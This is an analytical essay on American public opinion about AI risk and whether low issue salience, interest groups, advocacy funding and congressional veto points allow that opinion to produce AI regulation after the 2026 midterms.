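# Public opinion, political salience and the regulation of AI risk in the United States

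## Public concern, political priority and how a technology comes to be regulated

Most Americans favor more government regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), but very few base their vote on it. Their worries include loss of human control over AI systems, misuse by criminals or hostile states, job losses, and harm to children. The term AI risk covers all of these. Opposition to data centers, the buildings that house AI computers, is a separate matter because it is mostly about power bills, water and land, and opponents may have no view about AI systems.

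In October 2026, 66% of the respondents in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, but only 21% put AI among the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. After the midterm elections in November, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan reported that only 1% of respondents said AI had driven their vote, the lowest share of any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers.

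These answers are consistent, because people can want a rule and still choose their representatives for other reasons. The dispute is over whether public support that doesn't decide votes affects the chance that a rule is written.

### Opinion, salience, intensity and regulatory momentum

An opinion is the side a person takes on an issue. Someone who thinks the government should test powerful AI models before companies release them has an opinion on AI regulation, even if they never think about it again.

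Salience is how much weight the issue has in the person's political choices. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out the standard model of voting in which this weight appears. Each voter has a position on each issue, each candidate has one too, and the voter prefers the candidate who stands closer overall. In its simplest form:

overall distance = b₁ × |S₁ − Q₁| + b₂ × |S₂ − Q₂| + …

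Here S is the voter's opinion, or position on an issue, Q is the candidate's position, and b is the issue's salience, or the weight the voter gives it. The weights add up to 1.

A hypothetical voter is 8 points from candidate A on AI, on a ten-point scale, and 1 point from candidate B. On living costs, the voter is 2 points from A and 4 from B. The remaining weight falls on issues where the candidates are equally far from the voter, so it does not affect the comparison.

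| | AI weighs 0.02, living costs 0.50 | AI weighs 0.20, living costs 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from candidate A | 0.16 + 1.00 = 1.16 | 1.60 + 0.80 = 2.40 |
| Distance from candidate B | 0.02 + 2.00 = 2.02 | 0.20 + 1.60 = 1.80 |

The voter picks A in the first column, despite strongly disliking A's AI policy, and B in the second, although the voter's opinion about AI is the same in both. If A and B held the same position on AI, the issue would not decide the vote no matter how much weight the voter gave it.

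Pollsters can't directly observe how much weight an issue has in people's choices, so they usually ask the most-important-problem question, in which people name the single issue that matters most, from a list or in their own words. Wlezien objects that the answers mix how much people care about an issue with how badly they think it is going. A voter may care a great deal about national defense and never name it in peacetime. Because each person names only the worst problem, an issue can also be named more often during peace and prosperity, or less often during inflation, when nothing about the issue itself has changed. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" hardly helps. Jennings and Wlezien compared the two versions in British data and found strikingly similar answers, driven mostly by how serious people thought the problem was. So a tiny share naming AI as the top problem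 is good evidence that other things trouble people more, but weaker evidence that AI has no weight in their choices.

Intensity is how far a person will go for an issue. Two parents may both favor limits on chatbots for children and consider the issue when they vote, but one of them also testifies at the state capitol, gives money to a candidate and calls the legislator's office every month. A small group of such people is an intense minority. Writing for the political science site Good Authority, the political scientists Alex Kustov and James Dennison use intense minorities to explain why popular proposals fail. Polls find majority support in the United States for gun control and legal immigration reform, but smaller groups of opponents care more and vote accordingly.

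Regulatory momentum is movement toward binding rules, as shown by bills, hearings, votes, enacted laws and enforcement. A Senate committee that holds a hearing on an AI testing bill and votes to send it to the full Senate adds to momentum, but a senator's speech about the dangers of AI does not. These signs differ in strength, since legislators introduce far more bills than they pass, and a law that nobody enforces may change little.

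### From an event to a law

The argument that public concern will produce regulation depends on a sequence of steps. An event or warning draws news coverage, which raises public concern and makes the issue salient. Candidates then take positions, the issue reaches the legislative agenda, and legislators introduce a bill and pass it. For example, the event might be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions) erasing the patient records of a large hospital chain.

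First, the news has to reach people. An accident like this would be a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. A warning from researchers about something that hasn't happened yet gives editors less to show. Either can drop out of the news if it comes in the same week as a war or a market crash.

Coverage then has to make people worry about AI in particular. Viewers may instead blame the hospital's managers or hackers, or see a company's warning about its own product as advertising. If most viewers were already worried about AI, more coverage can't add much concern, and any effect has to come from changing how much priority they give the issue.

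Turning concern into salience is harder because attention is limited. Kustov and Dennison point to COVID-19, which became the top concern of voters worldwide and then gave way to economic worries as the crisis faded. In the fall of 2026, AI competed for attention with the cost of living and the war in Iran, the two issues voters most wanted the next Congress to take up (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). Concern about AI may also merge into other worries. A voter who fears losing a job to software may well tell a pollster that their main concern is the economy. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expected AI to be "background music" in the 2026 campaign, feeding anxiety about jobs and electricity prices (GZERO Media, *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*).

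Even if the hospital accident does make AI salient, candidates must still take distinct positions on it, and voters must be able to tell them apart. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, observed that in September 2026 both parties' positions were changing so often that voters had trouble working out what either planned to do. Candidates also have some reason to doubt voters who say an issue is important to them. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, used American election surveys from 1979 and 1980 that asked people how important various issues were to them. They found that people did not give more weight to the issues they called important when they judged candidates. This evidence is old, concerns other issues, and may cast more doubt on the survey questions than on salience itself, but a campaign strategist would be unwise to count on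 the vote of everyone who calls an issue very important. Super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates, can also discourage candidates from supporting AI rules by advertising against those who do.

A candidate who takes a position on AI and wins joins a legislature with a crowded calendar. Party leaders and committee chairs choose what gets a hearing, and a campaign promise to "do something about AI" does not oblige anyone to give the issue floor time.

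Once an issue is on the agenda, legislators still have to decide what a bill should do, and public concern alone does not settle that. A bill responding to the hospital accident might set security standards, make developers liable, or require a license to run AI agents in medicine. For some worries, legislators have few policies to draw on. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, was asked at the event Mills covered how policymakers should respond to workers' fears, and replied that he did not think there was yet "a robust policy response." The bill may also address a different worry from the one that started the process. In *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim grants that popular anger at AI companies may be the only way to get the most catastrophic risks onto the agenda. But he thinks this requires a coalition that cares about those risks as well as nearer ones,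 and he finds its foundations "shaky."

At the final stage, passage, a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to its content. Before the midterms, House Democrats signaled strong opposition to GAAIA, a federal AI bill, partly because they did not want to give Republicans a victory, according to Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. House Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too.

If each of these seven links held four times in five, independently of the others, an event would lead to a law about one time in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). This is only an illustration, and the links are surely not independent, since a shocking enough event would strengthen all of them at once. But it shows how strong public concern can coexist with few laws, even when each link usually holds.

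Regulation can also skip steps in this sequence. Kustov and Dennison note that people who care intensely about an issue can shape policy by calling their representatives and attending meetings, even where the issue changes few votes. A legislator alarmed by a briefing may also write a bill without waiting for voters to demand one.

Officeholders also influence the public. When they talk constantly about a problem, more voters come to see it as pressing. Journalists both lead and follow their audiences. Kustov and Dennison judge the research on deliberate agenda-setting to be mixed; politicians seem to be better at using existing attention than at creating it. Still, Daponte-Smith thought it worth watching for a politician who would make AI a prominent political issue, as Donald Trump did with trade. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, urged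 candidates of either party to try to do so. This complicates any test of the public's influence. If concern about AI rises after a senator begins campaigning on it and a bill follows, the public may have had little to do with the bill.

### Who can make the rules, and what a federal bill must survive

Congress can write rules that bind companies nationwide. It can also preempt state laws on the same subject, which means overriding or blocking them. A federal AI law can therefore leave companies with fewer duties than before if it replaces stricter state laws with a weak national standard.

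The president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but the next president can revoke it. Executive orders generally can't place new duties on private companies unless an existing statute authorizes them. The president can also put pressure on the states. Sanders and Schneier recount that in December 2025 Trump ordered the administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Agencies apply statutes Congress has already passed. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can pursue a company that deceives its customers about what a chatbot does.

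States pass their own laws. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* describes the requirement as active and enforceable but asks whether the law has "any teeth." Cities and counties control land use, which gives them power over data centers but very little over the AI models that run in them. Many states and localities also put measures directly to voters, which the federal government cannot do, and dozens of communities voted on data centers this way in November 2026.

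Courts make rules by deciding whether existing law covers a new harm. A few large damages awards could change how companies behave without any new statute. However, Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School, speaking at the event Mills covered, thought liability law would be inadequate for existential risk. Courts can also strike down rules that the other bodies have made.

A federal bill faces more obstacles than most of these. Each is a veto point, a stage at which one person or body can stop it:

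1. A committee, usually in each chamber, examines the bill. A chair who dislikes it can simply decline to schedule a vote.
2. The House passes bills by simple majority, but the majority party's leaders control which bills reach the floor.
3. The Senate also passes bills by simple majority. Ending debate on most legislation, however, takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill that 59 support. Budget bills can escape this threshold under a special procedure, but it covers provisions about spending and revenue, and a duty to test AI models would be hard to fit in.
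4. Both chambers must pass identical text.
5. The president can sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

On the morning after the midterms, Hashim (2026) calculated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that if Democrats ended up with 56 Senate seats, they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes and eleven to override a veto.

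The route to regulation is shorter in states and counties than in Congress. A state bill typically needs the approval of two chambers and the governor, usually without a 60% vote requirement, and a ballot measure can bypass the legislature. Public concern that doesn't lead to a federal law may therefore still lead to a state or county one.

### Why a midterm election matters

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters choose all 435 members of the House and about a third of the Senate. The results can affect AI policy in two ways.

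One way an election can affect AI regulation is by changing which party controls Congress. The majority party picks the committee chairs and schedules the votes, so a change of majority changes who can block a bill early on. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, lists what Democrats gained by winning both chambers in November 2026: power over investigations, spending negotiations and legislation, and the ability to block the president's nominees. An election fought over grocery prices can therefore put a legislator committed to regulating AI in charge of a committee, even if no voter was thinking about AI.

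Public concern can also affect regulation through what politicians learn, or believe they have learned, about voters. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) called the midterms the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. Afterward Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, read the results as support for AI guardrails and argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that the party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

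But election results don't show why people voted as they did, and a midterm is always partly a verdict on the president. A single result can also settle little. Mamo noted that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both grew more skeptical of data centers as election day approached, yet Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mamo took the shifts themselves as a sign of public resistance, but admitted that he had not seen either campaign's private polling. If he is right, both governors shifted because of how they expected people to vote, and they could have done so even if they were mistaken.

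### Three views of public concern

The first view is that public concern is already pushing rules forward, because politicians in both parties see where voters stand and expect the issue to grow. The second is that the concern is too weak to change the law, since people vote on other issues and organized opponents need to win at only one veto point. The third is that public pressure can produce rules, but they will be the wrong ones, because they will target whatever angers people most visibly and leave the gravest dangers unregulated.

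## The view that public concern is pushing regulation forward

The case that public concern is already moving AI rules forward comes mostly from people who want those rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, co-founded Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and has ties to three political committees, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quotes Carson when the group announced in June 2026 that it had raised more than that amount. He said the political risk for leaders was now "ignoring the public demand for safeguards" rather than championing AI safety.

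Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups and money in AI politics, reports that Anthropic had given nothing more by June but had given $40 million in total by November. Anthropic would have to obey the rules that Public First Action promotes. Its support may be sincere, or it may expect to cope with the rules better than smaller rivals would. The backers of Leading the Future, the main super PAC network on the other side, believe that regulation entrenches incumbents. Brad Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which reports money from philanthropies associated with the founders of eBay and Facebook, according to Mollenkamp, in *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI*.

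Three other advocacy groups make a similar case. The AI Policy Institute polls voters and presses for public oversight of very powerful AI. Public Citizen is a consumer group, and the Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the largest technology companies. None of them names its donors in its polls and statements making this case. The journalist Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer, a publication of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, counted the center among the groups backed by Anthropic's allies.

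The advocates have a reason to want legislators to believe them, because politicians act on what they expect of voters, rightly or wrongly.

### From wide support to action in Congress

The argument starts from support for regulation in both parties. In early 2026 the AI Policy Institute polled likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and eight states with competitive Senate races, and 81% of each group preferred guardrails to no regulation (*Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*). Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) compiled dozens of polls and concluded that any lawmaker aligned with the industry "is on the wrong side of public opinion." In the podcast episode *Brad Carson*, Carson argues that this opposition is historically unusual because AI, unlike electricity and the automobile, started out deeply unpopular, and he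 says its skeptics come from both parties.

Hashim concedes that the salience of AI is low. In an October 2026 poll by The New York Times and Siena, less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote. The share was slightly higher in battleground states, though still under 1%, and AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism there. In *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Hashim calls this remarkable for an issue that affected almost nobody's vote at the previous election. The ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a share under 1% is fewer than ten people in every thousand interviewed, so a few respondents can move an issue up or down several places. The rise from almost nothing is more persuasive, but it doesn't show where the share will level off.

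Some of the rise is deliberate. In February, Public First Action told Axios that it wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic (*Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, 2026). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which draws on surveys in five countries, recommends mobilizing people around everyday harms, such as harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. It argues that this makes AI more salient and creates "policy demand" for measures that also reduce larger risks. Carson similarly told Mollenkamp that voters' growing worries about jobs and children's safety would eventually create momentum for Congress to regulate. He also thinks that these more immediate harms weaken the institutions a country would need to deal with misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend.

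Finally, public concern can influence legislators before AI decides any election, if they worry that an opponent will use their record on it against them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, reported that seventeen months after the House vote, the Democratic group Tomorrow Together launched $4 million of ads attacking four House Republicans for it. All four lost. The ads may have made no difference, because the four had voted for a whole budget bill and were running in a terrible year for Republicans. But their colleagues may still conclude that even an obscure vote to block AI rules can be used against them in attack ads.

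Hashim's best evidence for this step is what campaigns chose to emphasize. In almost half of the key battleground races, the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its "redbox," the public web text it uses to show allied outside groups which messages to use. AI and technology also ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending. Campaigns have private polling and limited money, so they presumably thought the subject moved votes. But the redbox text focused on Republicans who had backed tax breaks for data center developers, and a candidate can win with that message without promising anything about AI models.

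*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) makes the strongest version of Hashim's claim, that voters want AI regulation and "no amount of PAC money can overcome that." This seems too strong, because the industry can still shape what a law contains when the public wants rules and a law passes. According to Transformer's own *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much weaker version of New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, than its author, Assembly member Alex Bores, had proposed, apparently at the request of technology investors.

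After the midterms Hashim added that members of Congress would fear the industry's PACs less, because those PACs had done badly. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), his colleague Veronica Irwin wrote that if voters put AI on the agenda in 2026, they would judge in 2028 whether politicians had managed to do anything about it. On this reasoning, Democrats should want a law before then, even though AI did not win them the House.

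### How a small group can swing a close race

Polls find that only 1% of people base their vote on AI. Carson responds that politics is "about stitching together intense voters," even if they are a small part of the electorate, and the arithmetic supports his argument within limits.

In a hypothetical district that casts 300,000 votes, candidate A is on course to beat candidate B by 151,500 to 148,500, a margin of 3,000 votes, or one percentage point. If 3,000 of A's supporters, 1% of all voters, switch to B because of AI, A loses 3,000 votes and B gains 3,000. The margin moves by 6,000 votes, or two points, and B wins by 3,000.

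If A had been ahead by ten points, 165,000 to 135,000, the same switch would leave A ahead by eight points, 162,000 to 138,000. To change a result, the number of people who switch must be more than half the margin. Few House races are close enough for 1% of voters to change the result, but a handful of seats can decide which party controls the chamber.

The calculation assumes that all 3,000 people change sides, and in the same direction. The effect shrinks quickly if they don't:

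| What the 3,000 people do | Change in the margin | Result in the one-point race |
|---|---|---|
| All switch from A to B | 6,000 votes | B wins by 3,000 |
| All vote for B when they would have stayed home | 3,000 votes | Tie |
| 1,000 switch from A to B; 2,000 already supported B | 2,000 votes | A wins by 1,000 |
| 1,800 switch from A to B; 1,200 switch from B to A | 1,200 votes | A wins by 1,800 |

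The third row is the most serious problem for Carson. A lifelong Democrat who tells a pollster that AI decided her vote for a Democrat has not changed the margin. The 1% in Buchanan's post-election poll who said AI had driven their vote may include many people like her. To measure their effect on the margin, a pollster would have to ask how they would have voted if AI had not been an issue.

Research on persuadable voters gives Carson some support. *Partisan preferences remain stable as decisive voters remain persuadable* (Ebanks 2026) uses six national surveys of 16,060 registered voters, taken between November 2020 and December 2025. An ever smaller group of persuadable voters decides close elections, and they vote on substantially different issues from committed partisans. Even if AI ranks low in a national poll, it could therefore rank higher among persuadable voters, though it could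 equally rank lower.

Voters who care intensely about an issue can also give money to candidates they can't vote for. When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, three-quarters of his campaign donations came from outside New York, many of them from wealthy supporters of AI safety. Bores lost the Democratic primary, but Hashim and Irwin point out that the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. It is unclear whether Bores's supporters changed Lasher's mind, but they did not lose a vote for regulation in that seat when Bores was defeated.

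### The comparison with abortion and guns

Hashim supports Carson's argument with two precedents, gun safety and abortion. He writes that neither has ever been among the top five issues for most voters, yet their single-issue supporters can be numerous enough to swing elections. The comparison holds in one respect, since an issue that ranks low in national polls can still hurt a candidate, but it is less convincing in others.

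In September 2026, both parties' positions on AI were still shifting, so people who voted on the issue could not rely on party labels to choose a candidate, as abortion voters usually can. That may be changing. In the four districts where Tomorrow Together ran its ads, voters trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable by seven to ten points, according to surveys the group commissioned and Curi reported.

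Agreement between the parties makes it easier to find 60 votes in the Senate for AI rules, but it also weakens the electoral pressure that this view relies on. If both candidates in a race favor AI rules, voters who care intensely about the issue have no opponent of those rules to vote against. If the parties divided over AI, these voters would have more influence on elections, but a bill would probably lose Republican votes.

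Another reason guns are an awkward precedent is that Kustov and Dennison used gun control as their example of a popular policy that an intense minority blocks. If AI is like guns, 81% support for guardrails predicts very little, and the outcome depends on which side has the intense voters. Advocates of AI rules may be better placed here than advocates of gun control. Gun owners vote, call their representatives and turn up at meetings, while the organized opposition to AI rules relies much more on money from companies and investors. There is little sign of a mass movement of citizens who vote to keep AI unregulated.

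Opponents of abortion organized for 49 years between Roe v. Wade in 1973, when the Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion, and the Dobbs ruling in 2022, when the Court ended it. The main AI safety PACs have existed for one election cycle. Their potential supporters also want different things. A parent who wants limits on chatbots for teenagers, for example, may not care whether the government tests frontier models. Even Dobbs had a limited effect on party loyalty. In Ebanks's surveys, which ran from before the ruling until well after it, partisan preferences stayed stable. Abortion can still tip close races, as Hashim says, but it took decades of organizing to make it that influential.

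### Research on whether policy follows opinion

Political scientists have tested the broader claim, that governments do what the public wants, on many issues other than AI. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, illustrates the method by asking whether the government spends less on space exploration after public support for that spending falls. Page and Shapiro found that policy often moved in the same direction as opinion, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They also concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but warned against assuming that American government is responsive in all cases.

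AI meets some of these conditions. The change in opinion looks large. In September 2024, 72% of Americans told YouGov they wanted more regulation of the AI industry, 15 points more than in a similar poll a year earlier, according to Public Citizen's compilation. The change also looks lasting, since later polls keep finding majorities for more rules. But AI is barely salient by the usual measure. Page and Shapiro also studied changes in opinion, so their result lends less support to the evidence advocates favor most, the high level of public support.

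The sociologist Paul Burstein's 2003 review is more encouraging for Carson. Burstein systematically coded the results of published studies and found that public opinion had a substantial effect on policy. The effect remained strong after accounting for interest groups, parties and elites, which matters here because public concern would have to influence AI policy despite industry lobbying. Salience made the effect larger, a conclusion that *Who Leads?* attributes to several scholars, including Burstein. The usual explanation is that politicians want to be re-elected. By this account, opinion about AI should already have some influence, and should gain more if salience keeps rising. Burstein cautioned that the findings generalize only to a limited extent. One plausible reason is that such studies need polls, and pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already in the news.

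A third line of research describes what happens to public demand once the government acts. In Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, the public sends a signal when policy is too "cold" or too "hot" and stops once policy has adjusted. In symbols:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is its demand for more. If the public wants 60 on a hypothetical scale of AI regulation and has 20, demand is 40. A new law that raises policy to 50 cuts demand to 10, but if a frightening accident then raises the desired level to 80, demand rises to 30.

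Wlezien tested the model on American defense spending and five social programs, and found that demand for more spending fell as actual spending rose. Soroka and Wlezien's *Degrees of Democracy* (2004) extended the work to Canada and the United Kingdom, and also examined whether governments respond to public demand. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), they discuss their later finding that television and newspaper coverage gives the public a good indication of where policy is heading.

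Wlezien expected this pattern where policy is clearly defined and salient to the public, and AI policy is neither. A defense budget is a single number, whereas AI policy consists of state laws, executive orders, lawsuits and agency decisions, and few voters could say whether it became stricter last year. Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner also write in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the thermostatic model fits partisan issues, while opinion on nonpartisan ones follows a different model. The thermostatic model may therefore not apply to AI regulation because support for it is bipartisan, the feature Carson values most.

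If the thermostatic model does apply, Carson can expect demand for AI rules to persist for as long as Congress does nothing, even if a bill fails. But a much-publicized federal law could satisfy many voters even if it required little of AI companies, and legislators would then have less reason to pass a stronger one.

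## The view that public concern is too weak to change the law

People who doubt that public concern will change AI law usually accept that most Americans want AI regulated. But they think few voters would punish a legislator for failing to regulate it, and that AI companies care far more than voters do about what a bill contains.

Shortly before the midterms, Hashim and colleagues reported that industry-backed groups were arguing that people did not hate AI enough for it to shift votes. The groups also accused AI safety organizations of trying to take credit for victories that would have other causes. Mills reported that Brent Buchanan, whose post-election poll put AI at 1%, called it "literally the bottom option." In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% of respondents picked AI as the most important problem facing the country.

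Like the safety advocates, the industry groups gain if legislators believe them. Leading the Future launched with about $100 million in backing. Its supporters include Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who could lose money under strict rules. Buchanan runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, but his finding that voters wanted a crackdown on AI companies hardly helps the industry.

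### How wide support can produce a weak law

Those who hold this view point out that people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster. A person who says yes to safety testing doesn't have to pay more for a chatbot, wait longer for a new model or give up another bill that Congress could have passed instead. At the event Mills covered, Andrew Mamo said that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. Someone who feels this way may agree to almost any AI safety proposal without caring much about a particular bill.

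Because few people vote on AI, a legislator can also disappoint the public with little risk of losing votes, while companies follow legislation closely. The economist Mancur Olson's account of collective action, which Gilens and Page summarize in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), explains why. Suppose a testing rule would cost each of five companies $200 million a year and be worth $10 a year to each of 250 million people. The public would gain $2.5 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the rule looks worthwhile. But each company could sensibly spend millions of dollars to stop it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon for $10. The example fits ordinary consumer harms better than catastrophic ones, because people who think AI might kill their children have much more than $10 at stake. That may be why some of them campaign so hard.

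Finally, legislators can give voters something visible that changes little. The evening news will probably cover a hearing at which senators berate an AI executive, but not an amendment that raises the size at which a model needs testing, even if it exempts most of the industry. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, summed up the message of some AI leaders as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really." Penniman wants a federal agency that evaluates AI systems before deployment, so this is an opponent's description, but it matches what the skeptics would predict.

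### Business power when few people are watching

*Quiet Politics and Business Power*, by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, examines how companies influence rules that the public ignores. It compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to layoffs and reorganizations, but the public rarely paid attention to the rules, and political parties and legislatures largely stayed out. Organized managers made the rules instead. Culpepper attributes their success to their greater capacity to lobby and to legislators' deference, rather than to campaign donations.

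The managers' advantage depends on public inattention. Culpepper (2012) states the main finding in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*: "business power goes down as political salience goes up." *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of the argument, gives the example of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. Accounting firms' conflicts of interest had been a dull technical matter until the scandal made them a public issue, and business then lost most of its ability to shape the outcome. In 2002 Congress barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and only three members of the House and no senators voted against the final bill.

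AI is in the news every day, but much of AI law is still quiet in Culpepper's sense. Many people have heard that chatbots may harm children, but very few have an opinion on how many days a developer should have to report a safety incident or which companies count as frontier developers. Legislators who don't know how companies train models have to ask people who do, many of whom work for those companies. Culpepper's work therefore supports the skeptics more strongly on what an AI law will contain than on whether one will pass.

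It also gives Brad Carson some hope, since the companies should lose influence if AI becomes more salient. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that populism has weakened business by attacking the deference to experts and elites that quiet deals depend on. Divisions among companies weaken business further, and AI companies are divided. Anthropic funds a campaign for safeguards that Leading the Future's backers oppose.

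Even so, companies can win fights that attract wide public attention. Culpepper describes a Swiss popular vote on an inheritance tax, in which united business associations helped turn the public against the tax by arguing that it would kill small and medium-size firms. Swiss business lost similar votes on immigration and executive pay. An AI company could likewise present a testing rule as a burden on start-ups, though this would be harder if a large competitor publicly supported the rule.

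### Average citizens and organized interests

Gilens and Page offer the best-known evidence that public opinion has little effect on American policy. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about specific proposed changes in federal policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among affluent people, at the 90th percentile. They then counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the change happened within four years.

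They then measured how strongly each group's position predicted the outcome, first alone and then with the other two held constant:

| | Alone | With the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem to influence policy until the analysis accounts for other groups. With those groups included, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens supported it. The chance was 16% when five powerful interest groups strongly opposed a proposal and none favored it, and 47% when interest groups were strongly favorable.

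Critics have challenged the conclusion about average citizens. Affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Bashir (2015) found only 185 questions on which the two groups took opposite sides, and the middle got its way on 47% of them. Bashir's simulation also suggested that the statistical method could badly underestimate the middle's influence. The simulation is weak evidence because it kept only about one in twenty of the datasets it generated, and those were unrepresentative. The count of 185 questions does not depend on the simulation. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the rich win*, similarly found that the rich and the middle agreed more than 90% of the time and that the rich won 53% of their disagreements.

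Researchers also dispute how much the remaining differences matter. Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up roughly where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that this was not an adequate account of representation, and pointed out that the affluent were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favored. Enns (2015) answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison used 5.1% of the data. Treating the middle equally in those cases would have changed about 20 outcomes, or 1.1% of the proposed policies.

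The newest criticism concerns a related method, in which Gilens looked only at policies that one income group supported much more than another. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this introduced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears or reverses when a researcher combines the parts. Four hypothetical policies show how:

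| Policy | Low-income support | Affluent support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 35% |

The affluent support A and B more than the poor do, and C and D less. Within each pair, the policy with 20 points more low-income support is 10 points more likely to be adopted. Across all four policies, however, the best-fitting line between low-income support and adoption is flat, so the poor seem to have no influence. The table doesn't prove that the poor have influence, since affluent support also rises within each pair. Enns accepts that it is impossible to tell from Gilens's data which income group politicians follow, but finds that policy reflects the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for business and other interest groups.

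The statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that this changes the political conclusion much, because influence surely increases toward the very top of the income scale. In an exchange published as *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”* (Gelman 2026), Enns agreed about the very rich but pointed out that the data do not cover them. The "affluent" in the study had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which makes them a poor stand-in for the investors who fund AI super PACs.

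Critics largely accept that changes favored by at least 80% of the public happened only about 43% of the time, and for AI this matters more than the dispute over income groups. By Bashir's count, the rate was only a little higher, at 52%, for changes favored by at least 80% of the affluent. Anyone who wants a new law is at a disadvantage, and most proposals for AI rules are new laws. Still, if AI guardrails were typical of proposals with this much support, they would have a fair chance of being adopted within four years, although the study doesn't show whether the resulting law would be strong.

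### How often states follow the majority

States offer another test, because many of them decide the same question separately. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared public opinion with state policy on 39 issues, including ones in abortion, health care, education and law enforcement, and found that policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. To estimate opinion in each state, they used national surveys to estimate how different kinds of people answered, then adjusted for the makeup of the state's population.

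They also found that policy responded strongly to opinion. Both findings can be true if a policy needs much more than a bare majority to be adopted. Suppose states adopt a policy only when at least 70% of residents support it. A state where support rises from 60% to 75% will change its law, but states with support between 50% and 70% will not adopt the policy even though most residents want it. Under such a rule, around 80% support for AI guardrails would be enough, but 55% support for a particular bill would not.

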